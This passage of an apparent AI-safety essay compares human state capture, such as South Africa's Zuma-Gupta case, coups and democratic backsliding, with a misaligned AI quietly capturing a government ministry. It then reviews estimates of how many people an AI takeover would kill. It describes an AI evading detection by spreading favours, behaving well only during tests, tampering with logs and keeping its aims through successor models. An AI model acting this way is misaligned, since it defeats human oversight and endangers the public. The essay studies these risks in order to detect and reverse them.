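Part of the disagreement is about whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. Davidson thinks that well-aligned AI could govern better than people, who are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to let it could be a grave mistake. Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship.

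Davidson also argues that people can wait, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand once it has begun and AI will be able to help solve it. That is reasonable for research but less so for staffing, because the benefits office can keep 500 caseworkers cheaply now, whereas if it waits it will have to try to find and train them while claims pile up.

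## How people have noticed and undone the capture of a state

The examples of the benefits office and the energy ministry are invented, but private interests have captured real governments, and people have sometimes won them back. To win one back, people have to notice that something is wrong, prove who is responsible, and have the means to act. They can do one of these and fail at another. Everyone notices a coup, for example, but about half of coups succeed. In South Africa, more than six years before the president lost office, people saw signs that a family of businessmen was steering the government. A judge finished establishing what had happened four years after he left.

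### Capture, bribery and influence

In the 1990s, a joint team from the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development looked for ways to fight corruption in formerly communist countries, according to NRGI's *State capture in transition*. In many of those countries, some firms had power over the state. Hellman and Kaufmann observe in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* that people usually picture corruption the other way round, as a bureaucrat extorting bribes from defenceless firms.

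*Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) defines state capture as firms privately paying politicians or officials to shape laws and regulations in their favour. Administrative corruption is pettier, and means paying an official to bend an existing rule. For example, a firm that bribes an inspector to overlook a faulty boiler has corrupted the administration, while a firm that pays a minister to write a safety standard only its own boilers can meet has captured part of the state. The paper uses the term "influence" when a firm shapes the rules without paying anybody, perhaps through old ties to the government.

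By this definition, the AI in the energy ministry has influence but has not captured the state, because it pays nobody. The lack of payments matters more than the label, because payments are often what investigators trace.

Hellman and colleagues measured capture with a 1999 survey that asked managers how much the sale of laws and decrees had affected their firms. Firms harmed by these sales could therefore provide evidence even if they had never seen anyone pay a bribe. Similarly, companies whose applications to connect to the grid kept falling down the queue might notice before the minister that the ministry had been captured.

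Firms gained from both capture and influence, but petty bribery brought them no specific benefit. Hellman and colleagues recommended more transparency and competition, and legitimate ways for firms to make their case. They thought reform would be especially hard where capture had created monopolies with powerful political allies.

### Zuma, the Guptas and the state companies

Jacob Zuma became president of South Africa in 2009. He was close to the Guptas, three brothers who had moved from India and built a group of companies. Zuma chose the ministers, and ministers had a say in who ran the state companies, whose executives signed some of the largest contracts in the country. Anyone who could influence Zuma's choice of ministers therefore had a good chance of influencing who ran the state companies and who won their contracts.

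One of these ministers, Malusi Gigaba, testified that he would not have been involved in operational matters. Raymond Zondo, the judge who later led the official inquiry, rejected this and wrote that Gigaba "was prepared to do wrong" for the Guptas or Zuma, Bizcommunity reported. The companies concerned included Eskom, which generates most of the country's electricity, the rail and port company Transnet, and South African Airways. Engineers still ran the power stations and crews still drove the trains, much as staff would keep working in a ministry that an AI had captured.

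There were early warnings. In 2011 the minister Fikile Mbalula told senior members of the ruling party, the African National Congress (ANC), that the Guptas had known about his appointment before Zuma told him. In 2013 a jet full of guests for a Gupta wedding landed at an air force base. Zuma's supporters dismissed allegations of corruption as a plot by opponents to stop them helping the poor, according to The Economist's *The rot that spread*.

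In December 2015 Zuma replaced his finance minister with a little-known member of parliament. Markets fell so sharply that he reversed the choice within days. Mcebisi Jonas, the deputy finance minister, then disclosed that the Guptas had offered him huge cash bribes to take the minister's job. According to a news report reposted by Unique Tokens, this affair brought the family's influence into the open. The Guptas denied wrongdoing.

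The next investigation came from the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, an ombudsman whose independence the constitution guarantees. In November 2016 she published *State of Capture*, which set out enough evidence to justify a full inquiry, and she ordered Zuma to appoint one under a judge chosen by the chief justice. Zuma fought the order in court and lost. Meanwhile, in mid-2017, journalists published a large collection of emails leaked from the Guptas' companies, which described their dealings with ministers and executives.

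In January 2018 Zuma named Zondo to lead the inquiry. A month later the ANC forced Zuma out to limit the damage to the party (Malay Mail, 2022).

### How long it took, and what it cost

Zuma resigned more than six years after Mbalula's disclosure, nearly five years after the wedding guests landed, and 15 months after Madonsela's report. For much of that time, people could see that something was wrong but couldn't prove how far it went or force him out.

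Proving the capture took even longer. Zondo's hearings began in August 2018 and filled more than 400 days. In January 2022, he wrote in the first part of his findings that "state capture has been established", Engineering News reported in *Graft probe makes damning findings against top officials*. He submitted the last part that June. The inquiry had taken almost four years and cost one billion rand, according to TechCentral.

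The ANC did not wait for Zondo's findings before dropping Zuma. A party can drop its leader when enough members think he has become a liability, without the proof a prosecutor would need in court. But the ANC could have acted sooner, and its delay was at least partly a failure of will. MyJoyOnline reported that Zondo asked whether the party had known everything and lacked the courage to stop Zuma. TimesLIVE's *From Zuma to Fraser to Cyril Zondo spares no one* (2022) reports that his final volume also criticised people who had watched the capture happen, including Cyril Ramaphosa, Zuma's deputy and successor.

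Estimates of the cost vary widely. TechCentral put the amount looted from the government at more than 500 billion rand. The Conversation's *State capture in South Africa* attributes 41 billion rand to tainted contracts at Transnet, 72% of the value of all such contracts, which implies a total of about 57 billion. The two totals clearly measure different things. Neither would fully count what blackouts cost shops and factories, or the years it takes to rebuild an engineering department.

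Much of the damage remained when the inquiry ended. TechCentral reported that, as of June 2022, police had made only a handful of arrests, some people implicated in wrongdoing still held senior government posts, and Eskom was still cutting off customers' power. Two of the Gupta brothers were in custody in Dubai, but the United Arab Emirates refused in 2023 to extradite them. Zuma has denied wrongdoing. The Economist pointed out that any prosecutions would depend on the same state that Zondo had shown to be badly weakened.

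### Coups leave no doubt and little time

A coup, by contrast, is easier to notice than to stop, because people see it almost at once but have very little time to act. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to remove its leader illegally and openly. Of these, 227 succeeded, or 49.7%. *Coups and regimes* summarises a longer version of the same data, with 245 successes in 491 attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses its own definitions, lists 472 completed coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54%.

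Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the result is known within about a week, partly because of this definition. The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days. Turkey's 2016 attempt unravelled within hours (Carnegie Endowment, *The Anatomy of Turkey's Botched Coup*, 2016). In Niger on 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to the military government for several hours before the government regained control (allAfrica, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, 2026). All three failed, but a successful coup can be just as quick.

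Noticing a coup does little to prevent it, and the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why. According to *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Good Authority's review of his book, he sees a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do whatever the others do, even if he would have preferred the government to survive. Singh told WNYC Studios for its *Breaking News Consumers Handbook* that plotters therefore seize the main broadcaster and announce that they have already succeeded. The Turkish plotters left a television channel on the air, and President Erdoğan used it. They also had a newsreader read out an anonymous statement, so no general showed his face or risked his career by making it.

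The most senior officers are best placed to make a coup look likely to succeed. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* cites Singh's count, in which almost 70% of coups by the most senior officers succeeded, compared with just over 40% by middle-ranking officers and under 30% by the lowest ranks. An AI that advised all the officers, as in Forethought's scenario, might make even a junior plotter's coup look likely to succeed without capturing a television station.

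An open seizure by an AI might also be less violent than people expect, so the absence of shooting would not be reassuring. Singh says that strong plotters take power quickly and almost silently, and that weak ones use force to compensate.

Powell and Thyne excluded plots that never became open attempts from these data, because such plots are hard to verify and governments invent them to justify repression. They also excluded sitting leaders who illegally gave themselves more power. Those leaders look more like captors of a state than like officers staging a coup, and researchers who study the decline of democracies track them instead.

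### How often countries recover from a slide

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores countries from 0 to 1 on how free their elections, media and associations are. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) use these scores to find slides towards autocracy, which they call autocratization. A slide begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and they count it only if the total fall is at least 0.10. They treat the slide as reversed if a substantial rise begins within five years of its end. Argentina's score, for example, fell from 0.52 to 0.1 after a coup in 1966 and rose to 0.57 by 1974.

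Between 1900 and 2022, countries reversed 98 of 204 completed slides toward autocracy, or 48%. Since the mid-1990s they have reversed 32 of 46, or about 70%. But another 40 were still under way in 2022, and if none of those countries recovered, the recent rate would drop to 37%. In a later count covering 1900 to 2023, Nord found 102 reversals in 198 slides, or 52%.

Those figures include countries that were already autocracies when the slide began, so the figures for democracies are more relevant to a captured ministry in a country that still holds elections. According to V-Dem's *U-turns*, democracy broke down in roughly 80% of slides that began in democracies, and in 46% of those slides it broke down and later came back. Where democracy came back, the decline usually reversed within about five years of its start. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had returned to its earlier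 level after a slide of more than a decade.

Delay very probably does harm, because a ruler who stays in office can replace more judges and election officials each year. But this pattern may be weaker support for acting early than it looks. Some of it may arise because countries with strong courts and oppositions recover sooner, however long they wait, and the researchers' five-year rule also favours quick recoveries.

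Recovery also tends not to last. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, looked at countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994. Within five years, nearly 90% had lost the level of democracy they had regained. Only Mali and Malawi kept it that long, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Argentina's 1974 recovery had ended in another coup by 1976.

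Bianchi and colleagues partly blame the people and laws that autocratic leaders leave behind. In Poland, the Law and Justice party filled the constitutional court with loyalists, and after the party lost power in 2023, the court blocked the new government's attempts to free public media from political control. In Sri Lanka, loyalists of President Mahinda Rajapaksa stayed in institutions that his successor had promised to reform. The new leaders could either follow the rules and let these officials obstruct them for years, or break the rules to remove them and weaken the law further. Some also liked the extra powers they had inherited.

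### Comparing quiet capture with open seizure

People defeated about half of all coup attempts within a week, and countries reversed about half of all slides, usually over several years. Reversing a slide differs from defeating a coup in more than speed, because people lose a good deal of their freedom before they get it back, whereas the plotters of a defeated coup never rule for long. Slides can also begin with a coup, as Argentina's did, so the V-Dem figures don't cover only quiet capture.

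Both datasets also leave out captures that nobody discovered. Businessmen who bought a few regulations might not change a country's democracy score by 0.10, and would not appear in a list of coups. So the known cases make quiet capture look easier to detect than it is.

Even with these gaps, the human record fits the view that quiet capture takes longer to notice and to prove. It is weaker evidence that quiet capture is harder to undo. South Africans had years to gather evidence and persuade the ruling party, while officers in a coup may have only a few hours to choose a side. Extra time helps only if people use it to find out what is happening, and the captors have the same years to strengthen their position.

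Many people who capture a state start with the press. In V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), governments censored the media in 32 of the 44 countries sliding towards autocracy. The leaked Gupta emails might have achieved very little without reporters willing to publish them.

### Noticing an AI that keeps the lights on

The Guptas' greed helped to expose them. The Conversation compares them to a parasite that harms its host, because the companies they exploited were close to collapse within a few years. In Olson's terms, they behaved like roving bandits even though they had settled in. An AI that depended on Eskom for electricity would have had a strong reason to maintain the power stations. South Africans might then have had fewer blackouts and less reason to ask who was choosing the executives.

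Blackouts were an unreliable warning of capture. MyJoyOnline noted that South Africans had suffered frequent power cuts since 2008, the year before Zuma became president. A utility can fail because of capture, bad management or old equipment, and one that works well isn't necessarily under people's control.

Human captors also have to trust other people to stay silent for years. Suppose 20 people know about a capture and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that all of them stay silent for seven years is 0.98¹⁴⁰, or about 6%. If only two people know, the chance is about 75%. Coup plotters need silence for only weeks or months, while capture gives human accomplices years to quarrel, feel guilty or look for a deal with prosecutors.

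An AI that slanted briefings would have no human accomplices, so it would not have to make anyone an offer that they could refuse and report to the press, as Jonas did. It would lose that advantage if it approached officials directly, the way Mythos 5 emailed the maintainers of a software project. Those emails left the maintainers with a written record and gave a stranger something to warn them about.

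People who suspected a captured ministry would therefore have to rely more on patterns. They could compare its rulings with those of similar ministries abroad, or ask disappointed applicants for evidence, as in the 1999 survey. An AI could make such patterns harder to see by spreading its favours among several companies, so that no single winner stood out.

### Proof from logs and replays

It could be easier to prove what an AI did than what a politician did. People who capture a state try not to write things down, and the Gupta emails were valuable because they recorded so much. An AI system in a ministry could leave a record of every document it read and every draft it produced, if officials had chosen to keep one.

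Investigators can also run the AI again with different information, as AISI did with Mythos 5. If an AI adviser had ranked companies' applications, investigators could switch the companies' names and see whether the ranking changed, and they might run a hundred such trials in an afternoon. Zondo had no way to test whether Zuma would still have dismissed his finance minister in 2015 without the Guptas.

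Trials with switched names could prove that an AI's choices were biased more easily than they could prove what it was trying to achieve. A ranking that favours certain data centres could come from a misaligned AI, but also from poor training data or a human who had tampered with the system. The trials would miss an AI that chose sites by a feature nobody had thought to test. An AI that recognised the trials might also behave well only while they lasted.

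The records also have to be out of the AI's reach, or it could tamper with them as Agent-4 does. Under Zuma, the domestic intelligence agency allegedly went after his political enemies, DW reported, but Madonsela and the journalists had sources the agency did not control. Investigators of a captured ministry would likewise need a copy of the logs on separate computers, and people or another AI to read them.

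If the AI ran only on the ministry's own machines, it couldn't flee the country. If it ran on a foreign company's servers, investigators would need cooperation from that company or another government, and South Africa's failure to extradite the Gupta brothers from Dubai suggests they might not get it.

### Who can still act

Term limits or old age eventually remove human rulers. South African presidents may serve only two terms, so Zuma would have had to leave in 2019 even if the ANC had protected him. He was also 75 when he resigned. An AI adviser has no term limit and does not grow old. Companies do replace their models every few months, which seems to limit how long any one model could hold power. But if the old model helped to train the new one, as Agent-4 does with Agent-5, the replacement might have the same aims.

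People can cut off an AI's electricity without convicting it of anything, an advantage they never had over Zuma. A president has legal rights, and supporters who may riot if someone removes him unfairly. An AI adviser running on a ministry's servers has no comparable protection under current law. A minister could suspend it for a month on suspicion, without 400 days of hearings like Zondo's. She could then look at what changed and switch it back on if the suspicion was wrong.

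She would need staff who could do the AI's work in the meantime, and the harm from doing without it might stop her. She would also need to be willing to switch it off. The ANC could have removed Zuma years before it did, and an AI that delivered reliable electricity would satisfy many more people than he did. If the AI had protectors abroad, or ran on servers outside the country, she might be unable to switch it off.

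South Africans could act partly because the Guptas had not captured everything. The Public Protector, some of the courts and part of the press remained independent, and a rival faction of the ANC was ready to take over. V-Dem researchers also attribute much of the recovery in other countries to independent courts and honest elections, usually with public protest or a united opposition. A family of businessmen needs time and money to buy each institution separately. But if the ombudsman's investigators, the judges' clerks and the newspapers all relied on copies of one misaligned AI, it could influence all of them at once, and the capture could become irreversible in much less than a decade.

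Removing the AI would not undo its decisions. In Poland, judges loyal to the former ruling party kept working for it after it lost an election. Even if an AI left no loyalists, it would leave years of rulings and companies that had spent billions because of them. If a minister discovered that the AI had skewed the queue for grid connections, the data centres it had put first would already be running. Their owners might have done nothing wrong, and could go to court to keep their connections.

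## An estimate of how many people a takeover would kill

People can take back captured institutions only if they survive the takeover. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die on average, with about a 25% chance that everyone would. The average covers all the ways a takeover could go, from almost no deaths to no survivors.

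Greenblatt leaves out takeovers by AIs that a human group controls and takeovers by AIs that gain power through trade and mostly keep their side of the bargain. An AI counts as killing someone if it changes them into an extremely different person without their informed consent. Extinction here means the takeover kills every human within 300 years.

### Three causes of death

The largest part of the estimate concerns what happens after the AIs have won. They would probably build industry as fast as they could, and Greenblatt expects this to kill everyone by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans or using up the biosphere for energy and materials. People would survive only if the AIs had some motive to keep them alive. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a very small motive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. That gives roughly a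 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough. He then adjusts for AIs that care a good deal about people and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, and ends up with a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

People could also die in the takeover itself. An AI might kill to improve its chance of winning or of staying in power, and AIs that tried and failed might kill many people too. If industrial growth does not kill everyone, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance of extinction.

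Finally, an AI might actively want to kill people, because they feature so heavily in its training that it could develop strange preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, because an AI that thought its aims through would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the people now alive.

| Cause | Expected share of people killed | Chance of extinction |
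|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 30% | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 25% | 5% |
| An active wish to harm | No figure, but an 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| All three together | About 50% | About 25% |

Adding the rows together would count some deaths twice. If the causes are independent, the chance that humanity escapes extinction from all three is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78%. That leaves a 22% chance of extinction, close to Greenblatt's 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds about 26 percentage points to the expected deaths, bringing the total to about half of humanity.

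### Why a weaker AI might kill more

Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people during the takeover itself. This weakens the hope that an AI that still needs people would take over more mildly, by capturing institutions. A vastly superior AI could leave billions of people alive because they couldn't threaten it. A weaker one would find it harder to make victory nearly certain without killing more people. If it had seized some power but not all of it, killing most people might also help it keep what it had. Greenblatt adds that having many rogue AIs would make it more likely that at least one of them stood to gain from mass deaths, for example in a pandemic.

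Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, makes a similar point in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. A weak AI might have to carry out threats to make people back down, or might find it hard to make sure people were harmless without killing them.

A dependent AI would probably also be weak in this sense, but if it killed a power station crew to remove a threat, it would cut off its own electricity. Greenblatt acknowledges this dependence only once, remarking that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period, but he doesn't quantify the effect.

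The number of deaths would depend heavily on whether people know a takeover is happening. Officials who think they are carrying out their own ministry's policy don't threaten the AI, so it has little reason to kill them to protect itself. But if the AI had captured only a few countries, governments elsewhere could still attack it, and it might need few of their citizens.

### Needing some people but not others

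Cotra and Lee think AI now needs tens of millions of people. As an illustration, if an AI needed 50 million workers, and each of them relied on ten other people for things like food, housing and medical care, it would depend on 550 million people, or about 7% of the world's population. The other 93% could die and the AI would still have its workforce. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and find out "how many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs".

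An AI would struggle to kill so selectively, because the people it needs couldn't all live in one area. An engineered virus would spread to them too. The AI could vaccinate its own workers, but they might not keep working after their families and suppliers had died. It could more easily let a famine or a regional war run its course in places that supply little of what it needs. Dependence might therefore protect a chip engineer in Taiwan and her neighbours, but not a farmer in a poor country where the AI uses no mines.

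An AI might kill people in order to need fewer of them. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), an AI called Sable sets off a plague that causes cancers. In SuperSummary's retelling of the story, a tenth of humanity is dead within six months. By then, every graphics processor in the world is running a smaller version of Sable, because it can work out a cure for each patient. So many workers have died that nobody resists automation anymore, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead.

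Sable gets its chips and robots from frightened people who need its help. This is close to capturing institutions, but Sable kills about 800 million people, or about a tenth of humanity, in the process. The plan is risky for an AI that depends on specialists. A chip factory's team of 100 engineers would lose ten on average and could probably keep going, but some smaller teams might lose the only person who understood a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the book's online supplement that they wanted a story that was especially slow and easy to understand, so they don't present it as the most likely one.

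### What it would cost to spare people

Once robots can do all the work, an AI no longer needs to keep anyone alive. Greenblatt still expects most people to survive the industrial growth that follows, because a powerful AI would give up so little by sparing them. He thinks sparing them would delay the growth by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, so a delay would matter to an AI that wants as much of the universe as it can get, but one this short would probably reduce its eventual resources by well under a billionth.

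The AI could keep people alive by moving them into shelters and ruining the planet outside, which they might not enjoy. Preserving the Earth would take more of the AI's resources, though Greenblatt thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth of them. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their minds, might take about a trillionth.

Greenblatt's argument holds only if the AI is willing to give up a tiny share of what it has, no matter how much it could do with that share. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a galaxy or more. An AI that liked having people around, but preferred what it could do with a galaxy, would not give one up to keep them.

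Even an AI with some concern for people might let them die if it were impatient. In Thompson's model, an AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 is patient enough to tax people instead of plundering them. But with a month's delay, it would lose about 0.4% of everything it hoped to gain, which is more than four million times a billionth. So an AI patient enough to keep people as workers could still be far too impatient to keep them alive once it no longer needed them. Greenblatt notes that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would care less about distant gains and be more willing to accept a deal.

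Competition could have the same effect. If several AIs were racing to expand and couldn't agree to slow down, one that paused to build shelters might lose a large share of resources to the others. Christiano thinks such conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. An AI might also neglect to save people. Human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny goals that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, and Greenblatt thinks it possible, though unlikely, that an AI would be too.

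### Soares and Christiano

Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone. It could take the energy in living things as well as the far greater energy in the Sun. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its power, the Earth would freeze.

Soares also argues against the hope that people would remain useful as trading partners. People keep cows because they don't yet know how to turn the same material into something they want more. The number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and people keep many of the remaining ones because they like them. An AI would keep us for our work only until it could make something better from the same atoms. After that, we would survive only if it cared about us, and he thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole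 alignment problem.

Christiano replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%. He put the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year in total, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, helping strangers and honouring gods they doubt exist. He expected AIs' preferences to be messy too, and saw many ways they could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made them. He thought the chance of that could be as low as 50%, "but not 10%".

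Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that didn't care about humans at all, and that he needed a further argument to show that AIs would be like that. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but that it might satisfy this preference by building a substitute. He also expected one AI to win quickly, which would leave little time for the conflicts that worry Christiano. Carl Shulman sided with Christiano and disputed Soares's argument that killing people would be easier than watching them in case they built a rival AI. Shulman replied that having several superintelligent guards for each person would not require many more resources than keeping the person alive.

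The analogy with people is some evidence, but it rests on one species, and nobody trained humans the way companies train AI. The estimate also depends heavily on how likely an AI is to care about people at all. A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave at most a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would care even a little, mostly because it might one day meet aliens who would pay to have humans alive. Replacing 85% with that figure lowers the chance that a small motive to keep people alive exists and works from about 70% to about 10%, and industrial growth would then probably kill nearly everyone.

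### Caring in the wrong way

Yudkowsky and Soares take the argument further in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. Even if an AI acquired a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", they expect its other preferences to distort that one. Just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might change humans. The AI might also grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die, or decide that nearly all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

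Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the book's example of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users talking. In one version, Mink prefers artificial conversation partners, so it kills all humans and makes its own partners. The reviewer says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at around 95 to 99%, though he says its staff are cagey about the number.

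These examples are a good reason to doubt that slight concern would give people a good future, but a weaker reason to expect everyone to die. An AI that tried to respect what people want would almost certainly learn that most of them want to stay alive, which is much easier to find out than what sort of society they would choose after a thousand years of thought. But an AI could fail before it got that far, as Mink did, by never caring about people, only about something they happened to provide.

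### Nearly everyone or almost nobody

John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, thinks a takeover that kills about half of humanity is improbable. He argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to fail suddenly, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals that had kept deaths low. He compares this to plane crashes, which usually kill nobody or everybody and rarely kill around half the passengers.

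Levin gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures with no takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. That number follows if every takeover falls into the first two groups and those in the second kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 0.89. This calculation excludes takeovers that kill fewer than 1% of people, such as a successful capture of institutions. People who didn't know they had lost control would have no reason to resist as desperately as he describes. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would also have a reason to stop before killing everyone.

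Another of Levin's arguments is harder to answer. He says that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually adopted a deluded or malicious persona. If a future AI did the same, it might kill people even if this greatly harmed its own interests. It would then matter little that the AI needed workers or that it would lose little by sparing people.

These numbers are estimates, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. Greenblatt calls his own notes "pretty low-effort", and he ran out of time to discuss in detail why an AI might care about people, although most of his optimism depends on that possibility. One commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about a third after more thought, and later to about 20%. Greenblatt doesn't think such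 differences should change what people do now, because people would be powerless after a takeover even if everyone survived.

### Does capture replace mass killing or postpone it?

Suppose an AI captured the world's main institutions without killing anybody, and otherwise had the motives Greenblatt expects. This would remove the deaths from the takeover itself, but not those from industrial growth or a wish to harm. If "many deaths" means about three-quarters of people, his figures for those two causes imply that about 35% of people would die in expectation, instead of 50%, and that the chance of extinction would be about 18%, instead of 25%. So on his numbers, most of the danger would remain after the takeover, although most people would probably survive.

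Capture would replace mass killing only if AI never stops needing people, which Lee gives a 10 or 20% chance, or if the AI wants people to live for some reason other than their work. That reason can be weak, but it has to apply to the people who actually exist and not to an improved substitute. The AI also has to be patient enough, and safe enough from rivals, to accept a short delay. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might be enough to produce such a motive. Most people would presumably not let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took very little effort, and an AI might feel much the same about us.

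Anyone who thinks capture would only postpone the killing has to assume that the AI has no such concern, that its other aims distort the concern into something people wouldn't survive, or that impatience or competition outweighs it. They don't have to assume that it hates people; the AI in AI 2027, for example, kills them only for their land.

Years of mild rule wouldn't show which side was right, because an AI that still needed workers would have to keep them alive whether or not it cared about them.
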